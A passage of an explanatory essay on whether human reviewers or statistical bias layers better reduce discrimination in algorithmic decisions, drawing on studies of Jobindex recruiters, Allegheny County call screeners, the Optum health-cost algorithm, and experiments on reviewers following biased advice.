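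The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft of the changes, GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, kept the rule on final decisions and added that reviewers should check the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Under the draft, departments would also record when staff override the system and use those records to find and correct faults. This would make review useful beyond the individual case, because repeated overrides for the same kind of applicant would be evidence that something is wrong with the model.

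Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls human oversight a fundamental safeguard but argues that the two laws don't do enough to ensure its quality or to give overseers a place in an organisation's governance. The scholar Ben Green goes further, arguing that people cannot do what such rules expect of them. None of these laws requires an organisation to show that its reviewers reduce discrimination. Evidence on that has to come from settings where researchers can compare the software's decisions with the reviewers'.

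### Recruiters and a recommender at Jobindex

The largest such comparison in hiring comes from Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal and recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people who might suit a vacancy, and contact those they choose. In 2023 Jobindex added a recommender, a model that compares the text of the job advert with each CV and lists the 100 best matches. Recruiters see this list first, and can either go through it and then search for more candidates, or skip it and search by themselves.

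Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy, more than 1.3 million in total.

Kaya and Bogers measured the selection ratio, here women's rate divided by men's, each month and averaged it over the 27 months. To see what would happen without recruiters, they took as many names from the top of each recommended list as the recruiter had contacted for that job. The ratio was 0.699 for those names, 0.813 for people contacted by recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.854 for people contacted by recruiters who used it.

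The study also followed recruiters through three stages: which candidates appeared on their screens, whose CVs they opened, and whom they contacted.

| | Skipped the list | Used it: candidates from the list | Used it: candidates from later searches | Used it: all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| Opened | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

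In every column, the ratio rises from one stage to the next. Kaya and Bogers think this is because recruiters examine candidates more carefully as they get closer to contacting them.

The two middle columns separate recruiters' review of the list from their own database searches. The people they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for the top of the list for the same vacancies, so their review made the selection more equal. The people they added by searching the database had a ratio of 0.876, the highest in the study. Most of the gain over the recommender therefore came from looking for candidates beyond the list. An organisation whose reviewers can only approve or reject the software's suggestions would miss that part of the gain.

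The more equal selections did not seem to make the recruiters less successful. Jobs with a higher ratio had very slightly more positive responses from the candidates recruiters contacted (a correlation of 0.067). But Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study cannot show whether more women got jobs.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the recommender together are "more than the sum of" their parts, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improved on the list. In the text, they report a difference of 0.063 between using and skipping the list, statistically significant at the 5% level, but the figures in their table differ by 0.041 (0.854 minus 0.813). The 0.063 matches the difference between later searches and skipping the list (0.876 minus 0.813), so it is unclear whether the 0.041 difference is statistically significant.

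A bigger problem is that recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed. If they used it more for jobs that attract women, the ratio would be higher for those jobs whether or not the list helped. The recommender's own output suggests something like this happened. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for jobs where they skipped it. By that estimate, the recruiters' ratio was higher than the recommender's by about 0.14 when they used the list and about 0.13 when they skipped it. Nearly all the apparent benefit of combining the two could come from the choice of jobs.

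Recruiters had already contacted some of the candidates on a list that favoured men, which may also explain why the later searches had the highest ratio. If only a limited number of people were qualified, a higher proportion of those left would have been women.

The recruiters' advantage over the recommender is harder to explain away, because it also appears when both dealt with the same vacancies. But the ratio is an uncertain measure of discrimination, because it compares the people chosen with everyone whose CV was online, qualified or not. An electrical company that contacts only electricians will contact mostly men, because 81% of the electricians' CVs at Jobindex belong to men. A low ratio there could reflect who trains as an electrician, and a higher one could mean that the recruiter searched more widely.

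Kaya and Bogers partly address this by comparing the people contacted with the CVs in each of 87 job categories. Women were still underrepresented among those contacted in about 85% of the categories. Recruiters contacted female electricians at 0.59 times the rate of male ones. Even among nurses and midwives, where women have 70.5% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.87. In executive management it was 1.39, in favour of women. The overall ratio for recruiters passes the American four-fifths test, which Kaya and Bogers use only as an illustration, despite the large gaps in some occupations. The study did not repeat this analysis for the recommender alone, so it cannot show whether recruiters narrowed the gaps within each occupation.

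Since 2021, Jobindex has also made it harder for recruiters to discriminate by hiding candidates' names, photographs, ages and genders. (Where candidates had not stated their gender, Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names when they could, and the trends were the same among those who had stated it.) Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommender's ratio may be lower because it learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photographs. If so, the study compares recruiters working under a fairer procedure with a model trained on the results of a less fair one. Reviewers who can see that an applicant is a woman might not do as well as Jobindex's recruiters.

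A fair test would compare four arrangements, and the study covers the two without a bias layer because Jobindex had not corrected its recommender for gender. Recruiters who skipped the list come close to an additional comparison, people working without the software. A layer like LinkedIn's could have changed the gender mix of the list before any recruiter saw it. The study shows that recruiters improved on an uncorrected list, but not whether an employer should pay for reviewers or for a layer. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and only he had access to the data.

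### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Research on child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives more detail about how reviewers depart from a model's advice. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from county records. The score estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

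An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong. Equal screen-in rates are therefore not obviously the right goal.

For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and show screeners the wrong scores for some children. To test whether screeners noticed the mistakes, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners did. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other evidence of the risk, because they could listen to the caller and look up the family's records.

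This strongly supports the claim that reviewers can catch wrong inputs, because it happened in real cases and the researchers had a correct score for comparison. It also contrasts with experiments in which reviewers follow biased advice. But a miscalculated score is easier to catch than bias in the underlying records. If the county has more information about poor families because they have used public services more often, a screener who checks the file will find the same one-sided information that the model used.

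De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared how often screeners investigated reports about Black and white children before and after the tool arrived. They found that screeners' willingness to follow the tool did not differ between the two groups in a way that would have added to earlier racial injustices. In other fields, researchers have found that people override recommendations more often for one group than for another, which creates a new disparity.

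For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and interviewed screeners. They estimated that the tool alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. With screeners making the decisions, the difference was 9 points. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reached the same main conclusion using updated data from the county. Like the recommender's results at Jobindex, the figure for the tool alone is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide by itself.

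In the interviews, screeners described assessing each family's situation as a whole and making allowances for what the tool leaves out. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the finding as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding its erroneous decisions. The smaller gap does not prove this, because the gap would also shrink if screeners overrode the tool at random. Suppose the tool alone would investigate 70% of Black children and 50% of white children. If screeners ignored a random half of its recommendations and tossed a coin instead, they would investigate 60% and 50%, and the gap would fall from 20 points to 10.

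Deciding by coin toss would also reduce the gap, but it would miss children in danger and subject families to investigation for no reason. The evidence from the software fault makes it unlikely that Allegheny's screeners were overriding the tool at random. To find out how much of the narrowing came from better judgement, researchers would need to know whether the overrides made decisions more or less accurate. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear-cut than their results on disparity, partly because accuracy is hard to measure.

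The tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home, which is itself an official decision. A screener who closes a case despite a high score may have misjudged the danger, or may have spared a family an unnecessary investigation. If the county removes the child two years later, the override counts as a mistake. If it does not, that may be because the child was safe or because nobody looked. Investigating a family also gives the county more chances to find a reason for removal, so the outcome depends partly on the screener's decision. Any estimate of how much overrides reduce accuracy has to account for these effects, and lower accuracy against the tool's own target would not prove that the screeners' decisions were worse.

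Another indication of accuracy is that, after the county introduced the tool, a larger share of the cases that screeners sent for investigation led to services for the family. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* gives this finding in its summary of De-Arteaga and colleagues' paper, and concludes that people and software together did better than either alone. The finding suggests that screeners did better with the tool than without it, although other things may have changed at the same time. It doesn't show that they did better than the tool alone, because the comparison includes no period in which the tool worked without them.

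*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere in child protection, compared investigations when workers had access to an algorithm's risk score and when they did not. Access reduced the racial disparity among children with low scores. The paper suggests that workers without a score may rely on stereotypes about a child's racial group, whereas a low score may prompt them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children.

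In Allegheny the screeners reduced a disparity in the software's recommendations, and in the experiment the software reduced a disparity in the workers' decisions. Both results favour using people and software together over using either alone, provided that each contributes information the other lacks. But workers in the experiment said they wanted greater equality, and according to the paper, the effect may differ where the families or the workers' beliefs and training are different.

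## The case that neither is enough

Neither bias layers nor reviewers change a system's aim. LinkedIn's layer reorders whatever list a recruiter's search produces, and a call screener in Allegheny County can override a score but can't change what the tool predicts, which is removal from home. Some critics think discrimination often starts with the aim. They argue that an organisation can use a layer's good figures to certify a system that predicts the wrong thing or serves an unjust policy, and can point to the reviewer when somebody complains.

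Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called people who want to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions "bias-blockers" and their opponents "bias-fixers". Other critics would accept a system if its owner first justified its purpose. Both kinds of critic often cite the same American health care case.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital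 automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The difference came from the target, which is what the developer trains a model to predict. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and the hospital used the prediction as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though all the patients had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors could each have reduced the care that Black patients received.

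To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used race directly, along with health records from the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which no model would have in advance. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, mistakenly attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

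Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of changing the target separately, by training three models on the hospital's data with race excluded. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled their share, a large effect but much smaller than the simulated one.

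### What a fairness check would have found

The usual measures can miss this fault, as an invented example shows. In it, only seriously ill patients ever have high costs, ill Black patients get less care than ill White patients, and a model predicts high costs perfectly.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seriously ill | 200 | 300 |
| High costs next year | 160 | 160 |
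| Flagged for extra care | 160 | 160 |
| Seriously ill but not flagged | 40 (20%) | 140 (47%) |

The model flags 16% of each group and makes no mistakes about cost in either. A layer that equalises errors against the cost label would have nothing to correct, and no model could be more accurate on that label. Yet the hospital would overlook nearly half of the seriously ill Black patients, and only someone with a separate record of patients' illnesses could discover this.

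The real algorithm also did well when judged on its own label, cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, for example, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues write that by this measure "one could call the algorithm unbiased".

Selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate for White patients. Someone who applied the four-fifths test mechanically would have concluded that White patients were at a disadvantage. A layer that equalised selection rates would have cut Black patients' share of those identified to 11.9%, although they were sicker than White patients.

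Equalising error rates might have done similar harm. Black patients had higher average costs overall ($8,442 against $7,540) because they had more illnesses. If they were also more likely to have very high costs, an equally reliable score would tend to produce more false alarms among them, as in Chouldechova's equation. A layer that equalised false alarms about cost would then have raised the threshold for Black patients.

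Hardt and colleagues recommend collecting more data before resorting to their correction, but more data may not help when the labels are biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which adding people from the disadvantaged group to the training data could make the group's results worse. Even when the labels were only fairly weakly biased against the group, leaving it out of the training data altogether was sometimes better.

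### Why doctors did not correct it

Doctors at the hospital reviewed each referred patient, with extra information from their medical records, and Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so the figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone.

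A doctor could hardly have noticed the pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians deal with alerts one patient at a time and can't judge how well a score works across a population. The hospital also did not refer patients who scored below the 55th percentile, so doctors might never have been asked about very low scores they would have disagreed with.

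The algorithm's developer, Optum, nevertheless cited the doctors in its defence. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reports that the company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because the cost model was only one of the things meant to inform enrolment, and the most important was "the doctor's expertise". In a statement reported by Healthcare Finance News, Optum also welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not answer the complaint that the model predicted cost.

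### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that the law encourages this kind of defence. He reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Of these, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, 14 stress the decision-maker's discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. Green doubts that people can provide such oversight, but he also makes an argument that would hold even if they could.

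If the police use face recognition to keep watch on a community, a reviewer who follows every correct recommendation and overrides every wrong one would prevent mistaken arrests, but the surveillance would continue. Critics would also find it harder to get the system withdrawn, because the police could show that it had excellent quality control.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green finds this reasoning circular. Judges have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, the court still had to decide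 whether it was good enough to be used that way.

He also argues that oversight rules shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation. "It wasn't facial recognition that failed," the chief said, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but their leaders had chosen the system despite public opposition. In Austria, the public employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when people objected.

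Allegheny County has likewise defended its screening tool by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own discretion. Green acknowledges that screeners did catch miscalculated scores, so the defence has some merit, but reviewers can be useful and still serve as an excuse. His argument is strongest against rules that treat a reviewer's presence as sufficient, and he does not propose letting software decide alone.

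Instead, he would make government agencies justify a high-stakes tool before using it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the tool is reliable, that its target can be measured validly, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. Before relying on staff to oversee the tool, the agency would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, to test whether people can oversee it and whether it improves their decisions. After launch, the agency would monitor overrides for racial disparities.

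The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have needed the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

If a government agency had been buying the algorithm, this would have shown the choice of cost to people outside the company. But a council can approve an unjust policy, especially if the people it harms have few votes. Refusing a tool also leaves the decision to people. The computer scientist Rayid Ghani told Nature that in his team's unpublished comparisons in public health, criminal justice and education, machine-learning systems were biased, but less so than people. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can reform its decisions in other ways, though his proposal does not ensure that it will.

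### Asking who sets the goal

Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to examine the goals of private systems too. An audit such as those New York City requires for some hiring tools can certify an unequal policy if the audit begins after the organisation has chosen the objective. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and an audit then lends it authority, even if nobody intends to deceive.

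Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test" to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears its errors, and who can contest a decision. An auditor would record which alternatives the organisation considered, including not automating, and check that people can get mistakes corrected by someone responsible for the decision. People affected by the system would also have a say in its goal before launch. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the test to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, which they say already contain parts of it.

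They believe that the test would have made it impossible to treat the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. That seems optimistic, because cost was the industry's usual target, and an evaluation by the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how accurately they predicted it. A developer could have sincerely written that sick people cost more. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes a more demanding check, in which the developer and the health system ask what the target measures and for whom, then compare scores with claims and clinical records for each group; the comparison with clinical records would have revealed the problem.

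### The reply from the people who found the fault

Outside researchers found the health-care fault through statistical checks. One of them, Sendhil Mullainathan, thinks the case supports technical correction. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), he contrasts it with an earlier experiment in which he and Marianne Bertrand spent months sending employers fictitious résumés. White-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks, but the result did not show which firms were discriminating or how to stop them. The health-care researchers could examine the algorithm's output for each patient and compare the races directly.

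The repair was also technical. Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the company, Obermeyer and colleagues kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. The revised model was a prototype, which they hoped to build into a later version of the product.

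Software may even help to detect a bad target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the same problem, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. It reports that the method could identify which of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) would minimise the bias. But the researchers had to supply the three targets, so somebody first had to think of illness as an alternative and have records of it.

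This is good evidence that statistics can reveal a bad target. It is weaker evidence for bias layers, because the repair changed what the decision model predicts, as the critics had asked, and a layer does not change the target.

### When the aim is the dispute

The audit also depended on outside researchers having the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the patients' medical records, an opportunity that Obermeyer and colleagues describe as rare. The day after *Science* published the study, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it. This put the burden of proof on the company, as Green recommends, but hospitals had already been relying on the software. Mullainathan himself says that the United States lacks the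 regulation his optimism depends on.

Even with access, someone has to choose the new target. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy and that "the hard part is: what is that other variable?" A count of chronic conditions may miss undiagnosed illness in people who rarely see a doctor. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar concern about a model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung-cancer screening. That target seems closer to what patients want than predicting who will get cancer, but the model could underrate the benefit of screening Black Americans because their average life expectancy is lower, partly for social reasons.

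The health-care repair was possible because Optum was willing to change what the algorithm predicted. The programme was also meant, at least partly, to save money, and a health system that cared only about savings could have defended cost as the right target. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias to this choice between reducing costs and widening access to care. An auditor can show how many sick people each choice leaves out, but no fairness measure can determine which goal the health system should have.

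The same is true of a city that uses software to select welfare claims for investigation, as Amsterdam tried to do with a model it had corrected for bias. An auditor could establish whether the city wrongly investigates one group more often than another, but claimants might object to the investigations even if the rates were equal. Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprints an essay in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus make this point about predictive policing. Kusner and Loftus, who have developed technical methods for fairness themselves, warn that in some cases an algorithm "would paper over a system that needs fundamental change".

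## Whether reviewers correct biased recommendations

The records from Jobindex and Allegheny County show how people handled one system's advice, but not what they would have done with fairer or more biased advice. To find that out, researchers have to change the advice while keeping the applicants the same. Two recent experiments did this, and in both, biased advice shifted people's choices towards the group it favoured.

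The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which leads people to ignore correct advice. To correct bias, a reviewer has to avoid both, rejecting the biased recommendations and accepting the rest.

### Fair and discriminatory advice for 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran its experiment with people who hire or lend for a living. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and played a lending game, in which a loan of 100 points grew to 300 and the applicant decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details which applicants would do well.

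The "generic" models used sex, nationality, age, education, income and the score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. They learned to favour men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left out sex and nationality, which reduced accuracy from just over 91% to 84.5%. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the team had first tried a toolkit of bias mitigation methods but could not get satisfactory results for both characteristics at once.

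In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw a fair model's grades for each applicant, and a third saw a generic model's. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. They told those with a model which kind it was, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

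Professionals without advice slightly favoured women, picking the woman about 54% of the time when choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike. This bias disappeared among those who saw the fair model's grades. Among those who saw the generic model's grades, it turned into a bias against women, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. (The full report's summary describes this new bias against women, but a passage in its detailed results says only that the bias against men shrank.) The change was clearest among male professionals, who favoured women when they decided alone and men when they had the generic model's advice.

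The fair model did less to reduce nationality bias. Professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and Germans were as biased against Italians with the fair model as without it. The model gave no grade for nationality, but professionals could still see the applicant's nationality on the screen. Reviewers can still use a characteristic that a model leaves out, which is a reason to hide such details from them, as Jobindex does.

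The best-known finding is that the professionals were equally likely to follow both kinds of model, but they hardly followed either. Even when the grades most strongly favoured one applicant, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Because the models had so little influence, the experiment had little chance of showing that people trusted one more than the other. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, nevertheless concludes from the finding that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

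Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. It also cost the professionals money, because the applicants they picked did no better than applicants chosen at random. Bankers with the generic model picked borrowers who repaid about 110 points on average, compared with about 120 for the borrowers the model recommended. The true benefit of following the model was probably smaller, because it was trained on these same applicants.

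The warning about discrimination seems not to have changed how people saw the models. Professionals with the generic model rated it as fair as the others rated the fair model. Only 17% of professionals had said beforehand that an applicant's sex was irrelevant to them.

This result gives little support for relying on reviewers, but the study left out the main thing reviewers are supposed to contribute, which is information the models lack. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same facts about each applicant. The professionals couldn't phone an applicant or read a CV, so they could only weigh those facts differently from the models, which they did badly.

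Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why a professional might not override a discriminatory recommendation. They generally put their employer's interests first, and some would have accepted one that fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially discrimination by software. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

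The interviewees also believed they were better than software at judging individual cases, especially the qualities that emerge in an interview. Their choices in the experiment do not support this belief, though the experiment used interview scores, which are a poor substitute for actual interviews.

### Résumé screening at the University of Washington

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They recruited members of the American public online and analysed 528 people's choices. Participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, half well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and half badly paid (such as housekeeper).

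For each job, a participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to pick three. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In each remaining trial, they recorded which group got two of the three places.

Each participant screened candidates for one job without recommendations and then for three jobs with recommendations from simulated software. In one trial, the software recommended one candidate from each group. In another, it was moderately biased, at a level Wilson and colleagues had measured when three real language models ranked résumés. For the well-paid jobs, those models preferred white candidates to Black ones 83.5% of the time. In the third, the software was severely biased and recommended both candidates from one group and neither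 from the other. Some participants saw biases that matched common American stereotypes about race and status, and others saw the reverse.

The table gives the share of trials that favoured white candidates, averaged over the comparisons with Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates.

| Software's bias | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: choices | Badly paid jobs: advice | Badly paid jobs: choices |
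|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| None | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's choices did not differ significantly from the advice when its bias was moderate, but they resisted slightly, by 9 to 15 percentage points, when the bias was severe.

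The 90% in the table is the share of trials in which white candidates got two of the three places, not their share of the places. Converting the results to selection rates makes them easier to compare with other studies. When the advice was moderately biased in favour of white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants selected 87.5% of the white candidates and 62.5% of the others, a selection ratio of 0.71. With unbiased advice, the ratio was close to 1.

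Few studies come this close to comparing a reviewer plus a bias layer with a reviewer alone. Participants made the final choice in both conditions, and the unbiased advice represented the output of an ideal layer. Correcting the advice removed the gap, while leaving participants to correct for the bias themselves barely reduced it. However, the researchers simulated a perfect correction, and no real layer is perfect.

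The test also made it hard for reviewers to correct the bias. Four candidates were equally qualified, so participants who followed the advice made no mistake they could have noticed. Using a recommendation to break a tie is sensible if the recommendation is unbiased, and each participant saw only one moderately biased set of recommendations, which was not enough to reveal a pattern. Participants had no job at stake, and they picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of trials, which suggests that some paid little attention.

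Wilson and colleagues report one measure that might help. Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the other half took it afterwards. The test, which some employers use in training, measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures about status. For the well-paid jobs, people who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates, but none of these individual differences was statistically significant. They also found no significant interaction between taking the test first and the kind of advice people saw. The test may have changed people's choices in general without making them better at resisting biased software.

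Doubting the software protected people from some biased recommendations but not others. Among people who said the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias that matched the stereotype, with white candidates recommended for well-paid jobs and the others for badly paid ones, changed choices by only 4 points on average. Severe bias against the stereotype changed them by 49 points. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people resist a bias they recognise. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they noticed the bias.

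### Better than the software, worse than people alone

These results seem to contradict those from Jobindex and Allegheny County, where reviewers narrowed the software's gaps. Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The field studies compared reviewers' decisions with what the software would have done alone, while the experiments mainly compared people who had biased advice with people who had none.

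In the Washington study, when the software recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates in 90% of trials. That was 10 percentage points less than the software but 41 points more than people without advice, so reviewers corrected only a little of the software's bias and became much more biased themselves.

The same may be true of the European experiment. The professionals ignored most of the advice from the generic models. Those models gave sex high importance, so they would probably have produced a larger gap on their own than the professionals did. This is a guess, because the experiment had no group in which the software decided alone.

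Adding a reviewer may therefore help somewhat when an employer already uses biased software. But an employer whose recruiters treat applicants fairly could make its decisions worse by buying the software, even if the recruiters keep the final say.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges are a better test of accountable reviewers. They have experience and wide discretion, and they hear evidence that no risk score includes.

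Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia after judges began to receive scores that predicted reoffending. In an earlier version, they found that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, though judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims other than predicting crime. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

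According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, the economist Albright studied who benefits from such departures in Kentucky, where courts have used a formal assessment of defendants' risk since 1976. The state later added a recommendation to the scores judges were already using, which made it possible to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of learning the defendant's risk. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 50%.

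Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who is then arrested for a violent crime, the judge can point to the official advice. On this account, judges followed the advice partly for this protection, which didn't depend on whether the advice was right.

Albright also found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The recommendations therefore widened the racial gap in lenient bail among defendants whom the software treated identically.

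In a hypothetical example, 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same score, and without a recommendation judges would grant lenient bail to 40 in each group. The state then recommends leniency for all 200. Judges grant it to 24 more white defendants and 16 more Black defendants, bringing the totals to 64 and 56. Both groups are better off, but white defendants now receive lenient bail more often, a disparity that neither the judges nor the software would have produced alone.

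Such a gap does not prove that individual judges were prejudiced. Albright found that some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others. If the judges who followed them least heard more cases with Black defendants, the gap could widen even if every judge treated both groups alike. Someone who checked only the recommendations would miss the gap whether or not the judges were prejudiced.

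### What people choose from a balanced list

A bias layer can also correct a list of candidates and leave the choice to a person. LinkedIn's trial measured the lists but not the sex of the candidates recruiters chose. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied that choice in an experiment with more than 4,900 online workers in the United States.

Each participant saw eight fictional profiles of people in one occupation and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned male or female names and pronouns to the profiles at random, so any preference for one sex had to come from the participant. The eight profiles were 25%, 50% or 75% female, and 100 people saw each mix for each of 14 occupations.

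Someone who ignores sex when choosing four people from a list of four women and four men will not always choose two of each. Of the 70 possible choices, 36 include exactly two women and one includes all four. Out of 100 unbiased participants, about 51 should therefore choose two women, and one or two should choose four. Peng and colleagues tested whether the actual choices fitted this pattern.

They found no significant bias in ten of the 14 occupations when the list was balanced. The table shows three of those ten and the four in which bias persisted.

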